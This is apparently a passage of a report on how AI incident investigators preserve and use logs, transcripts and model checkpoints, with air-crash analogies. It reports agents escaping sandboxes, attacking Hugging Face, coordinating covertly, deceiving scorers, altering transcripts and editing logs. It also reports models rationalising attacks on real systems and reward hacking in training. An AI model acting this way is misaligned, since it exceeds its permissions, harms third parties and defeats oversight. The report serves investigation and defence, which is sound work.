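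Malaysia extended the MH370 search contract by a year in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). Primera Hora's *Reanudan la búsqueda del vuelo MH370 desaparecido hace casi 13 años* reported that about 7,430 km² remained to be searched and that Voice370 had announced the search would resume on 6 December. On 5 December, The Straits Times' *MH370 families hope resumed search will finally bring answers after 12 years* (2026) still said the search was due to resume the next day.

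### Why investigators rebuilt TWA 800

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, twelve minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Divers recovered both recorders from roughly 36 m of water within about a week, but the recordings ended at the moment of the explosion and did not show its cause. A bomb, a missile, a structural failure and a fuel-tank explosion were all still possible. Many witnesses described a streak of light, and laboratories found traces of explosives on a few pieces of wreckage, so the FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's safety investigation.

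Over about ten months, ships and divers raised more than 95 per cent of the aircraft, and investigators rebuilt a large section of the fuselage in a hangar. The whole investigation cost tens of millions of dollars.

Raising most of the wreckage, like using good sonar, makes a failure to find something stronger evidence that it was not there. A bomb or missile leaves distinctive damage, such as small pits and craters in the metal, but it may do so in only one part of the aircraft. If that damage was equally likely to be anywhere and investigators would always recognise it, finding none in half the aircraft would have been only twice as probable without a bomb or missile as with one. Finding none in the 95 per cent they raised was 20 times as probable.

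The NTSB's 2000 final report on TWA Flight 800 found no damage characteristic of a bomb or missile, and judged the missing areas of the aircraft too small to have contained all the damage either would have caused. The traces of explosives found on the wreckage had other possible sources, including a police dog training exercise on the same aircraft weeks earlier. The agency concluded from the damage and the order in which pieces had fallen that fuel vapour had exploded in the tank at the centre of the wing.

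Investigators never established for certain what ignited the vapour. The most likely source seemed to be a short circuit that sent excess voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring. But they knew enough to act, because a tank without flammable vapour can't explode, whatever the source of ignition. In 2008, American regulators required airlines to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable.

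The Air France investigators could leave most of the aircraft on the seabed because they expected the recorder data to explain the accident. On TWA 800, investigators could use the wreckage, but not the recorder data, to distinguish between the main explanations.

### What carries over to AI incidents

The reasoning about empty searches applies directly to AI. For example, an empty result from the AI agents that read the July transcripts for METR is only as informative as the agents' chance of finding evidence that was there. A missing alert is weak evidence that nothing happened if the monitor may have been switched off.

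A second beacon was little help as a backup, because whatever destroyed the first in a crash was likely to destroy the second. Two records of an agent's actions have the same weakness if both are on a server that the agent controlled.

Other lessons apply less well to AI incidents. Wreckage is unique, and raising it can damage it, so crash investigators have to choose carefully what to move and who examines it first. AI investigators can copy a digital file exactly and let several teams work on it at once. They can also re-run a saved model under different conditions, which is impossible with a crash. If a re-run can answer the question, recovering a lost record of the original event matters less.

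But digital evidence is often much easier to lose than the data on a flight recorder. The Air France and Westwind recorders were built to survive a crash and remained readable after years under water. A recycled cloud machine may leave nothing to recover after a few minutes. An AI developer that lets a machine be wiped usually can't correct that decision later, as the Australian bureau did after six years.

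Aviation also has a long record of failures. Stone and colleagues could use nine similar accidents, and the TWA investigators knew how a bomb damages aluminium. AI investigators have no comparable collection of incidents with established causes, so they may recover an artefact at great expense before anyone knows how to interpret it.

The sums spent on recovering evidence in aviation aren't a good guide for AI incidents. Part of the last phase of the Air France operation went to recovering the dead, and relatives have been among the main supporters of the search for MH370. Few AI incidents so far have involved anything like this, so a budget that was right for finding an airliner may be far too high for recovering a deleted log.

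Finally, people are more likely to remember recoveries that worked. Welsh notes that the Air France paper appeared in a collection promoting highly successful uses of statistics. The Westwind decision is well known because a Senate committee investigated it, and MH370 because of the scale of the loss. Cases in which investigators left a recorder on the seabed and nobody missed it are much harder to find. These four cases can show how a recovery helped or failed, but not how often recovery is worth the money. To estimate that, somebody would have to list every such decision, including refusals, before its outcome was known, and record what each recovery cost and whether it changed any conclusion.

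## Logs and transcripts

Logs are the closest thing an AI investigation has to a complete record of events, but they are spread across many machines and often several companies. A developer may hold an agent's written reasoning while a victim holds the only reliable record of what the agent did. An investigator who can't obtain or read every log needs to know what each one can show.

### What each layer can settle

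According to Ezell and colleagues, users' prompts and outside material such as web pages help investigators identify contextual causes, while system prompts and scaffold logs help them identify system causes. The chain of thought, the model's outputs and actions, and metadata such as timestamps and identifiers help with every type of cause, including cognitive errors.

The table sorts the layers by the questions they can answer. The weaknesses are mostly inferences from how these systems work.

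| Layer | What it can help settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | Whether somebody planted an instruction, or the user's request was ambiguous | Doesn't show which input the model acted on |
| Chain of thought | The agent's stated reasons, and whether it noticed a limit | May differ from what really drove the action |
| Model outputs | What the agent tried to do | Doesn't show whether the attempt worked |
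| Scaffold logs | Whether a filter, permission check or other component failed | Covers only the components that somebody chose to log |
| Tool-side and network logs | Whether an action took place, and what it affected | May not show which agent acted, or why |
| Identifiers and timestamps | Who acted, and in what order | Agents share accounts, and clocks disagree |

In the deleted database example, the model's outputs would show the agent sending the delete command, but only the database's own log could confirm that the command ran, when it ran, and under whose account.

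The EchoLeak case shows how little outsiders can determine without these records. In 2025, researchers reported this flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, which let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffold had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would want the model's reasoning as well as the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs.

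In July, the chain of thought also gave evidence of the agents' motives. According to the account Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents had broken in to steal the test solutions. METR could read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Its AI classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89, so either motive would fit most of the agents. When the classifier had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or other runs for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these labels closely, so the order of the two motives is less certain than the presence of both.

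Written reasoning can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations didn't match how they had reached their answers, and another study in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating. The July agents were probably more candid. They planned openly to deceive the scorer and seemed not to expect it to read their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on chains of thought may have contributed. Such training could make this evidence less reliable.

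Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a tool-side log may show only where on a web page an agent clicked, when the investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". They also recommend recording the identity behind each tool call and the full chain of delegation, because an agent may act with a user's permissions, with its own, or on another agent's instructions.

Without such identifiers, hundreds of agents that share credentials and machines can look like one. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's description of the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent" that ran on several OpenAI models. METR counted about 700 agents. The company may have used the singular loosely, but a victim would find it hard to reach METR's count from its side.

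When investigators combine logs from several machines, differences between the clocks can put events in the wrong order. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page at 12:00 and deletes a database at 12:01, but the web proxy's clock is two minutes fast. The proxy records the page visit at 12:02, so the combined log shows the deletion first, and the page appears not to have caused it. Investigators can prevent this mistake by noting each clock's error on the first day, which takes a few minutes.

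### What to keep by default

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, and the firms that deploy their agents, keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component. Each record should include a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and the identity of the model or component. Companies would keep these records for a set period, and longer if an investigation required it. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. They suggest longer periods for agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or come across material about weapons, even if nobody has reported a problem.

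Tool records would also cover how the agent gained access, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after use. The model's own log can miss these details. For example, a browser agent's screenshot log may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Pustozerova and colleagues, writing in September 2026, want more extensive records because they are considering attackers. They call for records of every read and write to the agent's memory, all messages between agents, and a comparison of what the agent was allowed to do with what it did. They do not settle how long before and after an incident the records need to cover. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, would add organisational records, such as approvals, documented safeguards and design changes made after release. These can reveal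 bad decisions by staff that would not appear in technical logs.

None of this helps if a customer has an agreement under which the provider stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may then be impossible, and suggest restricting who can have such an agreement. A provider could also require these customers to keep their own logs.

### How METR and Redwood chose their records

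METR and Redwood's investigation shows how much the choice of records can affect the findings. The team couldn't query the main model, so it relied mostly on the agents' messages and transcripts.

The messages came from the part of Artifactory's cache that agents had used as their main board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July and found about 20 million files and directories. Agents had started the names of their messages with the same two letters, which put them at the top of the list that other agents saw. A search for those letters returned 1.2 million entries. About 87 per cent of these were pieces of files that agents had split up. By reassembling them, the team identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

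This search discarded 94 per cent of the entries because of two letters, so the team checked the remainder with an OpenAI researcher. A random sample did not look like messages, but over 90 per cent of it seemed to come from agents cheating on cyber tasks.

Choosing the transcripts was harder. During the team's first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, roughly 285 in total. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities agents had used.

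On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of transcripts. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because reconstructing the full record would take substantial extra time. On the second visit, the team tested how much was missing by taking 100 random messages and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of these to agents in its transcripts. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them, so its original search for the attack had missed the agents behind most of these messages.

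Fifteen messages were too few to measure the gap. Three of 15 is consistent with a true share of about 4 to 48 per cent, while 25 per cent of 300 narrows the range to about 20 to 30 per cent. But the team was deciding whether to ask for more transcripts, and the small sample gave it good reason to do so.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July in which the board's address appeared. With those from the first set, the team had about 1,300.

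This search selected agents because they had used the board, regardless of what they did there, so it also found agents that had done preparatory work or worked on something else. The team could now identify the writers and readers of most messages. It found that one agent had sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to that agent. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, turned out to be an agent's name, usually that of this coordinator. The team had earlier thought it was a stage of some project. Before the third visit, the team had still been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

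Investigators often start by searching for the harm they already know about, which is quick but can miss records of its causes. Those records are usually earlier and may not mention the victim. Selecting every record from a shared place, account or period brings in more irrelevant material, but it doesn't require investigators to assume what happened. Outsiders can also check a simple rule like this more easily than a complicated selection, which is important when the company under investigation does the searching.

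### Looking for gaps

The team repeated its test on the larger set, using 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July. AI agents traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that wrote them, and linked another six to an agent in the set. METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that its transcripts record a little over 90 per cent of it.

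These conclusions are plausible, but a sample of 100 is small. With one failure in 100, the true share of messages from agents in the set is probably at least 95 per cent, though "well over" is a little too strong for this sample. With 93 exact matches, the share of activity in the transcripts could be between about 86 and 97 per cent.

Some activity is missing because container resets returned agents to an earlier state and erased their recent actions from the transcripts. Messages the agents had already sent stayed on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had lost its record this way, and it noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it didn't remember sending. Using a separate method, METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts apparently stop too early, because three sampled messages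 were sent between half an hour and three and a half hours after their senders' transcripts end. The team could detect these gaps because the messages were stored separately from the transcripts.

The test could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because the sampled messages and the rule for choosing most of the transcripts both depended on the board. Agents did communicate elsewhere, although METR's searches suggest that they sent only a small minority of the relevant messages there.

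Investigators could use Hugging Face's records to test whether the transcripts are complete. If they took 100 random actions from the company's reconstruction of the attack and found 80 in the transcripts, they could estimate that about a fifth of the recorded attack was missing from the transcripts. This estimate would hold whether or not the agents responsible had used the board.

### Rebuilding the timestamps

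The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the team that it didn't have enough time or computing to reconstruct them. The team therefore had to decide how much accuracy it needed and whether it could get that with less time and computing.

The team settled for estimating when each step happened. Agents sometimes learned the real time during a run, for example by asking the computer for the date or receiving a web response with the time on it. The team collected these moments and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw a clock at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with nine steps in between, this method would put the first step at 10:02 and the ninth at 10:18. The estimates would be poor if one of those steps had taken 15 minutes.

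To test the method, the team hid a known time and estimated it from the others, repeating this about 139,000 times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, nine in ten were within about a minute, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to be close together, so a hidden time usually has another known time close to it. The test also depends on the known times being correct.

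OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions. For the ten where the agent had seen a clock, the team's times were right to within a few seconds. For the other ten, which fell between clock readings, the team's estimates were right to within a few minutes. Using half of the limited retrievals to check the first group was sensible, because every estimate depended on those clock readings.

The second ten checks are less reassuring. If a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, ten random checks would still find none of the bad ones about 6 per cent of the time. They also didn't test actions before the first clock reading or after the last, where METR warns that estimates may be off by hours. The team would have learned more about the weakest part of its method by using a few of the 20 checks there.

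A timing error of a few minutes makes little difference to an hourly graph of the attack, but it can reverse the apparent order of two discoveries that agents made within minutes of each other. METR acknowledges that such errors may explain why some discoveries appear early. If a dispute depends on a few actions, investigators can ask for the exact times of only those actions.

Recording the times from the start would have been much easier. At 20 bytes per timestamp, and assuming 5,000 actions per transcript, exact times for all 1,300 transcripts would take up about 130 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

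### Altered records and independent copies

Agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of METR's transcripts, although all the alterations METR found were small tests. The broad account of the incident doesn't depend on any one transcript, but an investigator who had only one would need another record to check it against.

Agents often edited logs inside their own containers, but this had no effect on METR's transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately.

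The message board was more exposed. The team found agents trying to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. However, by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially changed the board, but can't rule it out. An automatic daily copy on a separate system would have removed most of that doubt without anyone needing to recognise the incident first.

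Investigators can protect a copy of a file by calculating its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If they give the hash to an outsider, a later match shows that the file hasn't changed since then. The match doesn't show that the file was accurate to begin with, so investigators should calculate the hash as early as possible.

Hugging Face's reconstruction provides a non-OpenAI record of the attack. It groups the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters and runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the text skybrian quotes. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives a count for each day.

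| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access and cleaning up |

Messages on the agents' board also peaked on 11 July, and METR's transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents on 13 July. Two teams working from different records therefore agree on the general course of the attack.

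The two records aren't completely independent, because Hugging Face relied on the agents' sandbox logs, where the agents might have been able to change or remove entries. Actions that also appear in Hugging Face's platform logs are better established than those known only from the sandbox. The total is a minimum, because it covers only what the company could recover.

### AI agents as log analysts

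Both investigations relied on AI to read their logs. Hugging Face ran AI agents over its full list of actions. At ten seconds per action, one person could read that list in about 49 hours, so a small team could check the agents' results directly. METR's transcripts were far too long to check this way.

METR used roughly $400,000 of computing, or about $300 per transcript, and part of it went on reading the same transcripts many times. The team ran twelve searches over the full set, each for a different behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn them. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the twelve searches would cover 78 billion tokens. That would take more than 32 hours at the original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, but just over three hours at the later limit of 400 million. The visit lasted only two days, so the higher limit may have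 mattered as much as the free credits.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed the alterations to transcripts. The share of agents showing a clear interest in tampering also depended heavily on the definition used. It was about 20 per cent under a narrow definition and about 50 per cent under earlier, looser ones.

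GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another AI agent to review the case, it suggested that Sol might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. A second opinion from the same kind of system may therefore repeat the error.

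About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught any. Using another developer's model for some of the reading would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its models' raw reasoning.

Investigators can check something a search finds by reading the passage, but an empty result is much harder to verify. To show that the search had missed a behaviour in fewer than 5 per cent of transcripts, people would have to read about 60 random transcripts in full and find no instance of it. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, which takes about 50 hours to read, they would need 3,000 hours.

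Reading 300 random passages of 2,000 tokens would take about 30 hours. If none contained the behaviour, investigators could conclude that it appears in fewer than about one passage in 100. But if the transcripts average only a million tokens, the full set has 650,000 such passages, so the behaviour could still appear in up to about 6,500 of them. METR's search found no agent that tried to alert humans, which is good evidence that agents rarely tried, but not that none did.

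METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Together, these points suggest using AI to find passages and having people interpret the ones on which the conclusions depend.

### Keeping everything or a sample

Storing text is usually cheap enough to keep every log rather than a sample, even though logs cost so much to read. The table assumes four bytes per token and a storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. The last two rows describe a hypothetical public service that handles 100 million runs a day, of 200,000 tokens each. The other rows assume five million tokens per run.

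| Records kept | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 1,300 transcripts | 26 gigabytes | $0.52 |
| 50,000 test runs | 1 terabyte | $20 |
| 5 million test runs | 100 terabytes | $2,000 |
| Public service, kept for 30 days | 2,400 terabytes | $48,000 |
| Public service, kept for 180 days | 14,400 terabytes | $288,000 |

Backups and search indexes would add to these figures, but even at ten times the price, storing METR's transcripts for a thousand years would cost a developer less than the team spent analysing them.

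Poor design can make logs much larger. A model typically receives its whole context again at every step. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the new text takes up 4 megabytes, but a log that copies the full context at each step would take up 2 gigabytes. A developer can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and listing which pieces were in the context at each step. This still provides the full context that Pustozerova and colleagues want.

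Images are harder to shrink than text. A run with 100 screenshots of 200 kilobytes each takes up 20 megabytes, 25 times as much as 200,000 tokens of text. A public service might reasonably keep only a sample of screenshots if it keeps the text of the pages.

Sampling whole transcripts does more damage, particularly when agents work together. A random 10 per cent of the July transcripts would have been more than enough to show that an attack had happened. But tracing a message from writer to reader requires both agents' transcripts, and a 10 per cent sample would include both only 1 per cent of the time. For a chain of three agents, it would include all three only 0.1 per cent of the time. The team's first set contained roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the attack activity. A random sample of that size would include both sides of only about 6 to 9 per cent of exchanges, which helps explain why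 the team found the coordination so hard to judge.

A company could instead keep only the runs that its monitors flag, but monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. A company that kept only flagged runs might have no transcript for many of the incidents that people reported.

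Privacy is a better reason than storage cost to delete logs. Suppose the invented service has 100 million users, a 1 per cent chance each year that its logs will leak, and an average harm of $10 per user if they do. The expected harm is $10 million a year, almost three times the cost of storing six months of text. These numbers are guesses, but they show why a company should consider the risk of a leak as well as the storage bill.

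Removing names reduces the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate it. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on identifying people in pseudonymised or aggregated data, and the text of conversations with an agent often contains personal details. Removing those details before storage can destroy evidence, because an attacker's instruction may be inside a private email. Ezell and colleagues would keep the complete log for investigators and put a redacted version in the incident report. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish between what a company records and what it discloses.

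A reasonable compromise for a public service is to keep full logs and transcripts long enough for people to notice harm and complain. After that, it could keep identifiers, timestamps and a basic record of tool calls, and delete most of the text, unless the law requires it to keep more. Full records are worth keeping longer for agents that can spend money or delete data.

The case for keeping full logs is stronger for internal tests like ExploitGym, where developers have little reason to keep only a sample. The conversations involve no customers, the text is cheap to store, and the models may be new and poorly understood. Agents may still collect private data, as they did in July, so developers need to restrict access to the logs.

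## Model checkpoints, training data and test environments

A complete log records what an agent did on one occasion, but it can't show whether the agent would do the same thing again or what it would have done with a clearer prompt. Investigators who have a checkpoint of the model can test both by running it again. They can also examine the model's internal activity and, if they have checkpoints from earlier in training, look for when the behaviour began.

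### What re-runs can reveal

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case where this work changed the conclusion. Several Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

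When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had often written that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. By 9 September, after more analysis, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Much of that analysis used resampling, in which researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the original transcript, edit the evidence it sees and check whether its actions change. Clearer signs that PyPI was a real system made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it did not attack only because it thought PyPI was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed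 that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, but there is less reason to think it would have prevented Mythos 5's.

In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic resampled the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. It may therefore have stopped only by chance, so the log alone could be falsely reassuring.

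Checkpoints also let researchers study activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Patterns in these activations can indicate whether the model's stated view matches its internal state. Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Storing activations in advance would be impractical. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer produces about 2 megabytes of activations for each token, at two bytes per number. A transcript of a million tokens would need 2 terabytes, as much as a model with a trillion weights. It's far more practical to keep the weights and feed the transcript through the model again when somebody needs the activations.

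Re-runs are weaker evidence of what a model would do when the stakes are real. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that correctly recognises a simulation from one that uses the idea as an excuse. This problem may be getting worse, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model.

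### What to save with the model

The weights alone aren't enough to recreate an incident. Investigators also need:

- the exact model version, and a record of which safety filters were on
- the system prompt, the task and the full context at the point where the re-run starts
- the scaffold version, the tools and the agent's permissions
- the responses that the tools returned
- the sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token, and the limit on how long it could reason
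- the scorer, where the incident happened in a test

The scaffold and system prompt can greatly affect how often a model misbehaves. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Using ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. Suppose a model misbehaved in half of its runs under the original conditions, but in only one run in 200 with the product's scaffold and system prompt. Investigators who re-ran it 100 times with the product's settings would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and might wrongly clear the model.

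The choice of tasks matters too. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This suggests that the test helped to provoke the behaviour, but doesn't show exactly how. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned, and agents presumably spend longer on tasks they can't solve. Re-runs could separate the effect of task difficulty from that of reasoning time by giving agents impossible tasks with little time and solvable tasks with plenty.

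The scorer is also evidence. METR reports that ExploitGym's designers think 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve using the intended vulnerability, but only 22 per cent went without a correct answer. If both figures are right, models must have got correct answers to at least 8 per cent of the tasks some other way. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers because it didn't check how an agent got them.

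Recorded tool responses are useful only while the new run follows the old one. If the agent originally opened one file and now opens another, there is no recorded response to give it. Resampling a single decision avoids this problem, but a longer re-run needs a working copy of the environment. The July environment would be hard to recreate because OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the research environment, Hugging Face has replaced at least some of the stolen credentials, and the original agents could talk to hundreds of others. The Artifactory storage that OpenAI preserved on 5 July could help investigators recreate the earlier activity, but they would need the copy OpenAI made on 20 July for the main message board, which dates from 8 July.

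### Why a re-run may give a different result

A model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, mainly because models usually choose each token partly at random. Investigators can reduce this variation by reusing the original random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, or by making the model always choose the most probable token.

Rounding can still change a model's output. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each small number is lost to rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The chips that run AI models make far smaller rounding errors, but they may add numbers in a different order depending on the hardware or how many requests they are processing together. Occasionally, this changes which token scores highest.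 Faulty hardware can also change an output.

Small differences accumulate because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of differing, a run of a million tokens would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of repeating exactly. For long runs, investigators should therefore compare how often a behaviour occurs instead of trying to reproduce the original word for word.

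Investigators may need many runs to reproduce a behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If a behaviour appears in a fifth of runs, a single re-run will miss it 80 per cent of the time, while 13 re-runs have about a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once.

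In the example of the deleted database, suppose that a model with the suspected disposition repeats the deletion in 20 per cent of clean re-runs, and a model without it does so in 1 per cent. One re-run without a deletion is only 1.2 times as probable if the disposition is absent as if it is present, so it is very weak evidence. Thirteen re-runs, all without a deletion, are 16 times as probable if it is absent. The value of the checkpoint therefore depends on having enough money and time to run it repeatedly.

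### When the behaviour began

Searching the training records may be the easiest way to find when a behaviour arose. Late in training, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for results that score well. Each attempt leaves a transcript, so investigators can see how often a behaviour occurred at each stage and whether it was rewarded.

OpenAI did this for training runs that contributed to the main July model, using the agents' written reasoning. It found that cheating rose over these runs. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the hidden library, copied it and received a reward. In one training run, attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task also became more common.

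In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Whether investigators find a point at which the behaviour began can therefore depend on how they define it.

This review is good evidence that the behaviour developed in training, but it doesn't establish which part of training caused it. The mix of tasks may have changed during the run, so agents could have cheated more because later tasks offered more opportunities. Running saved checkpoints on the same set of tasks would control for this. OpenAI also conducted the review itself, and METR's investigation didn't cover training.

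Anthropic similarly searched training transcripts for the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown. It found examples, but they didn't become more common over training, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. This suggests that reinforcement learning didn't strengthen the habit, though the model could have acquired it earlier, for instance from the text it was trained on before that stage.

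#### Finding the onset by bisection

If investigators have checkpoints from throughout training, they can find the first one that misbehaves by bisection, which halves the number of candidates with each test and so takes six tests for 64 checkpoints. This works only if the behaviour never goes away once it appears.

Suppose instead that the behaviour is present from checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 20, disappears, and returns for good at checkpoint 50. Investigators test checkpoint 32 first, find nothing, and rule out all earlier checkpoints. They then test 48, 56, 52, 50 and 49, and conclude that the behaviour began at 50. It did return there, but it first appeared at 10, so they will search the wrong training data for its origin.

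Further development can make a behaviour much rarer. Help Net Security reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, although these are separate releases rather than checkpoints from one training run. Before relying on bisection, investigators should test perhaps eight evenly spaced checkpoints to see whether the rate only rises, though this could miss a short-lived rise between two of them.

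Investigators also need a threshold for behaviour that emerges gradually or occurs only occasionally. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 2 per cent of runs before the onset and 30 per cent afterwards. If investigators run each checkpoint 20 times and count it as misbehaving when at least three runs show the behaviour, they will miss 3.5 per cent of the checkpoints that do misbehave. Over six tests, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 19 per cent. Running each checkpoint 40 times, with a threshold of five cases, reduces that chance to less than 2 per cent, but increases the search from six runs, at one per checkpoint, to 240.

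### Storage and the choice of checkpoints

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. To resume training exactly where it stopped, a developer also needs the optimiser state (running averages that determine how training adjusts each parameter) and usually a more precise copy of the weights. Together these typically add 12 bytes per parameter, bringing the total to 14 terabytes. The table uses the same assumed storage price as for logs, 2 cents per gigabyte a month.

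| Stored item | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of one checkpoint | 2 terabytes | $40 |
| One checkpoint with optimiser state | 14 terabytes | $280 |
| Weights of 64 checkpoints | 128 terabytes | $2,560 |
| 64 checkpoints with optimiser state | 896 terabytes | $17,920 |

Running the model costs much more than storing it. If it needs 16 chips at $3 an hour each, an hour of use costs $48, more than a month's storage for the weights. If each checkpoint needs 40 re-runs, which together take 20 hours on those chips, testing six checkpoints costs about $5,800 in computing. The staff time to rebuild the environment could easily cost more than that. Security can also cost more than storage. A specialist who costs $300,000 a year and spends a tenth of their time protecting the weights adds $30,000 a year, compared with $480 for storing one set.

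#### How many to keep

Keeping more checkpoints narrows the search for a cause. If a developer keeps *N* evenly spaced checkpoints and bisection finds the onset between two of them, investigators need to search only about 1/*N* of the training records. Let *c* be the cost of keeping one checkpoint, *S* the cost of searching all the records, and *p* the probability that an investigation will need to. The expected total cost is then

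*Nc* + *pS*/*N*

The first term grows with each extra checkpoint and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at *N* = √(*pS*/*c*).

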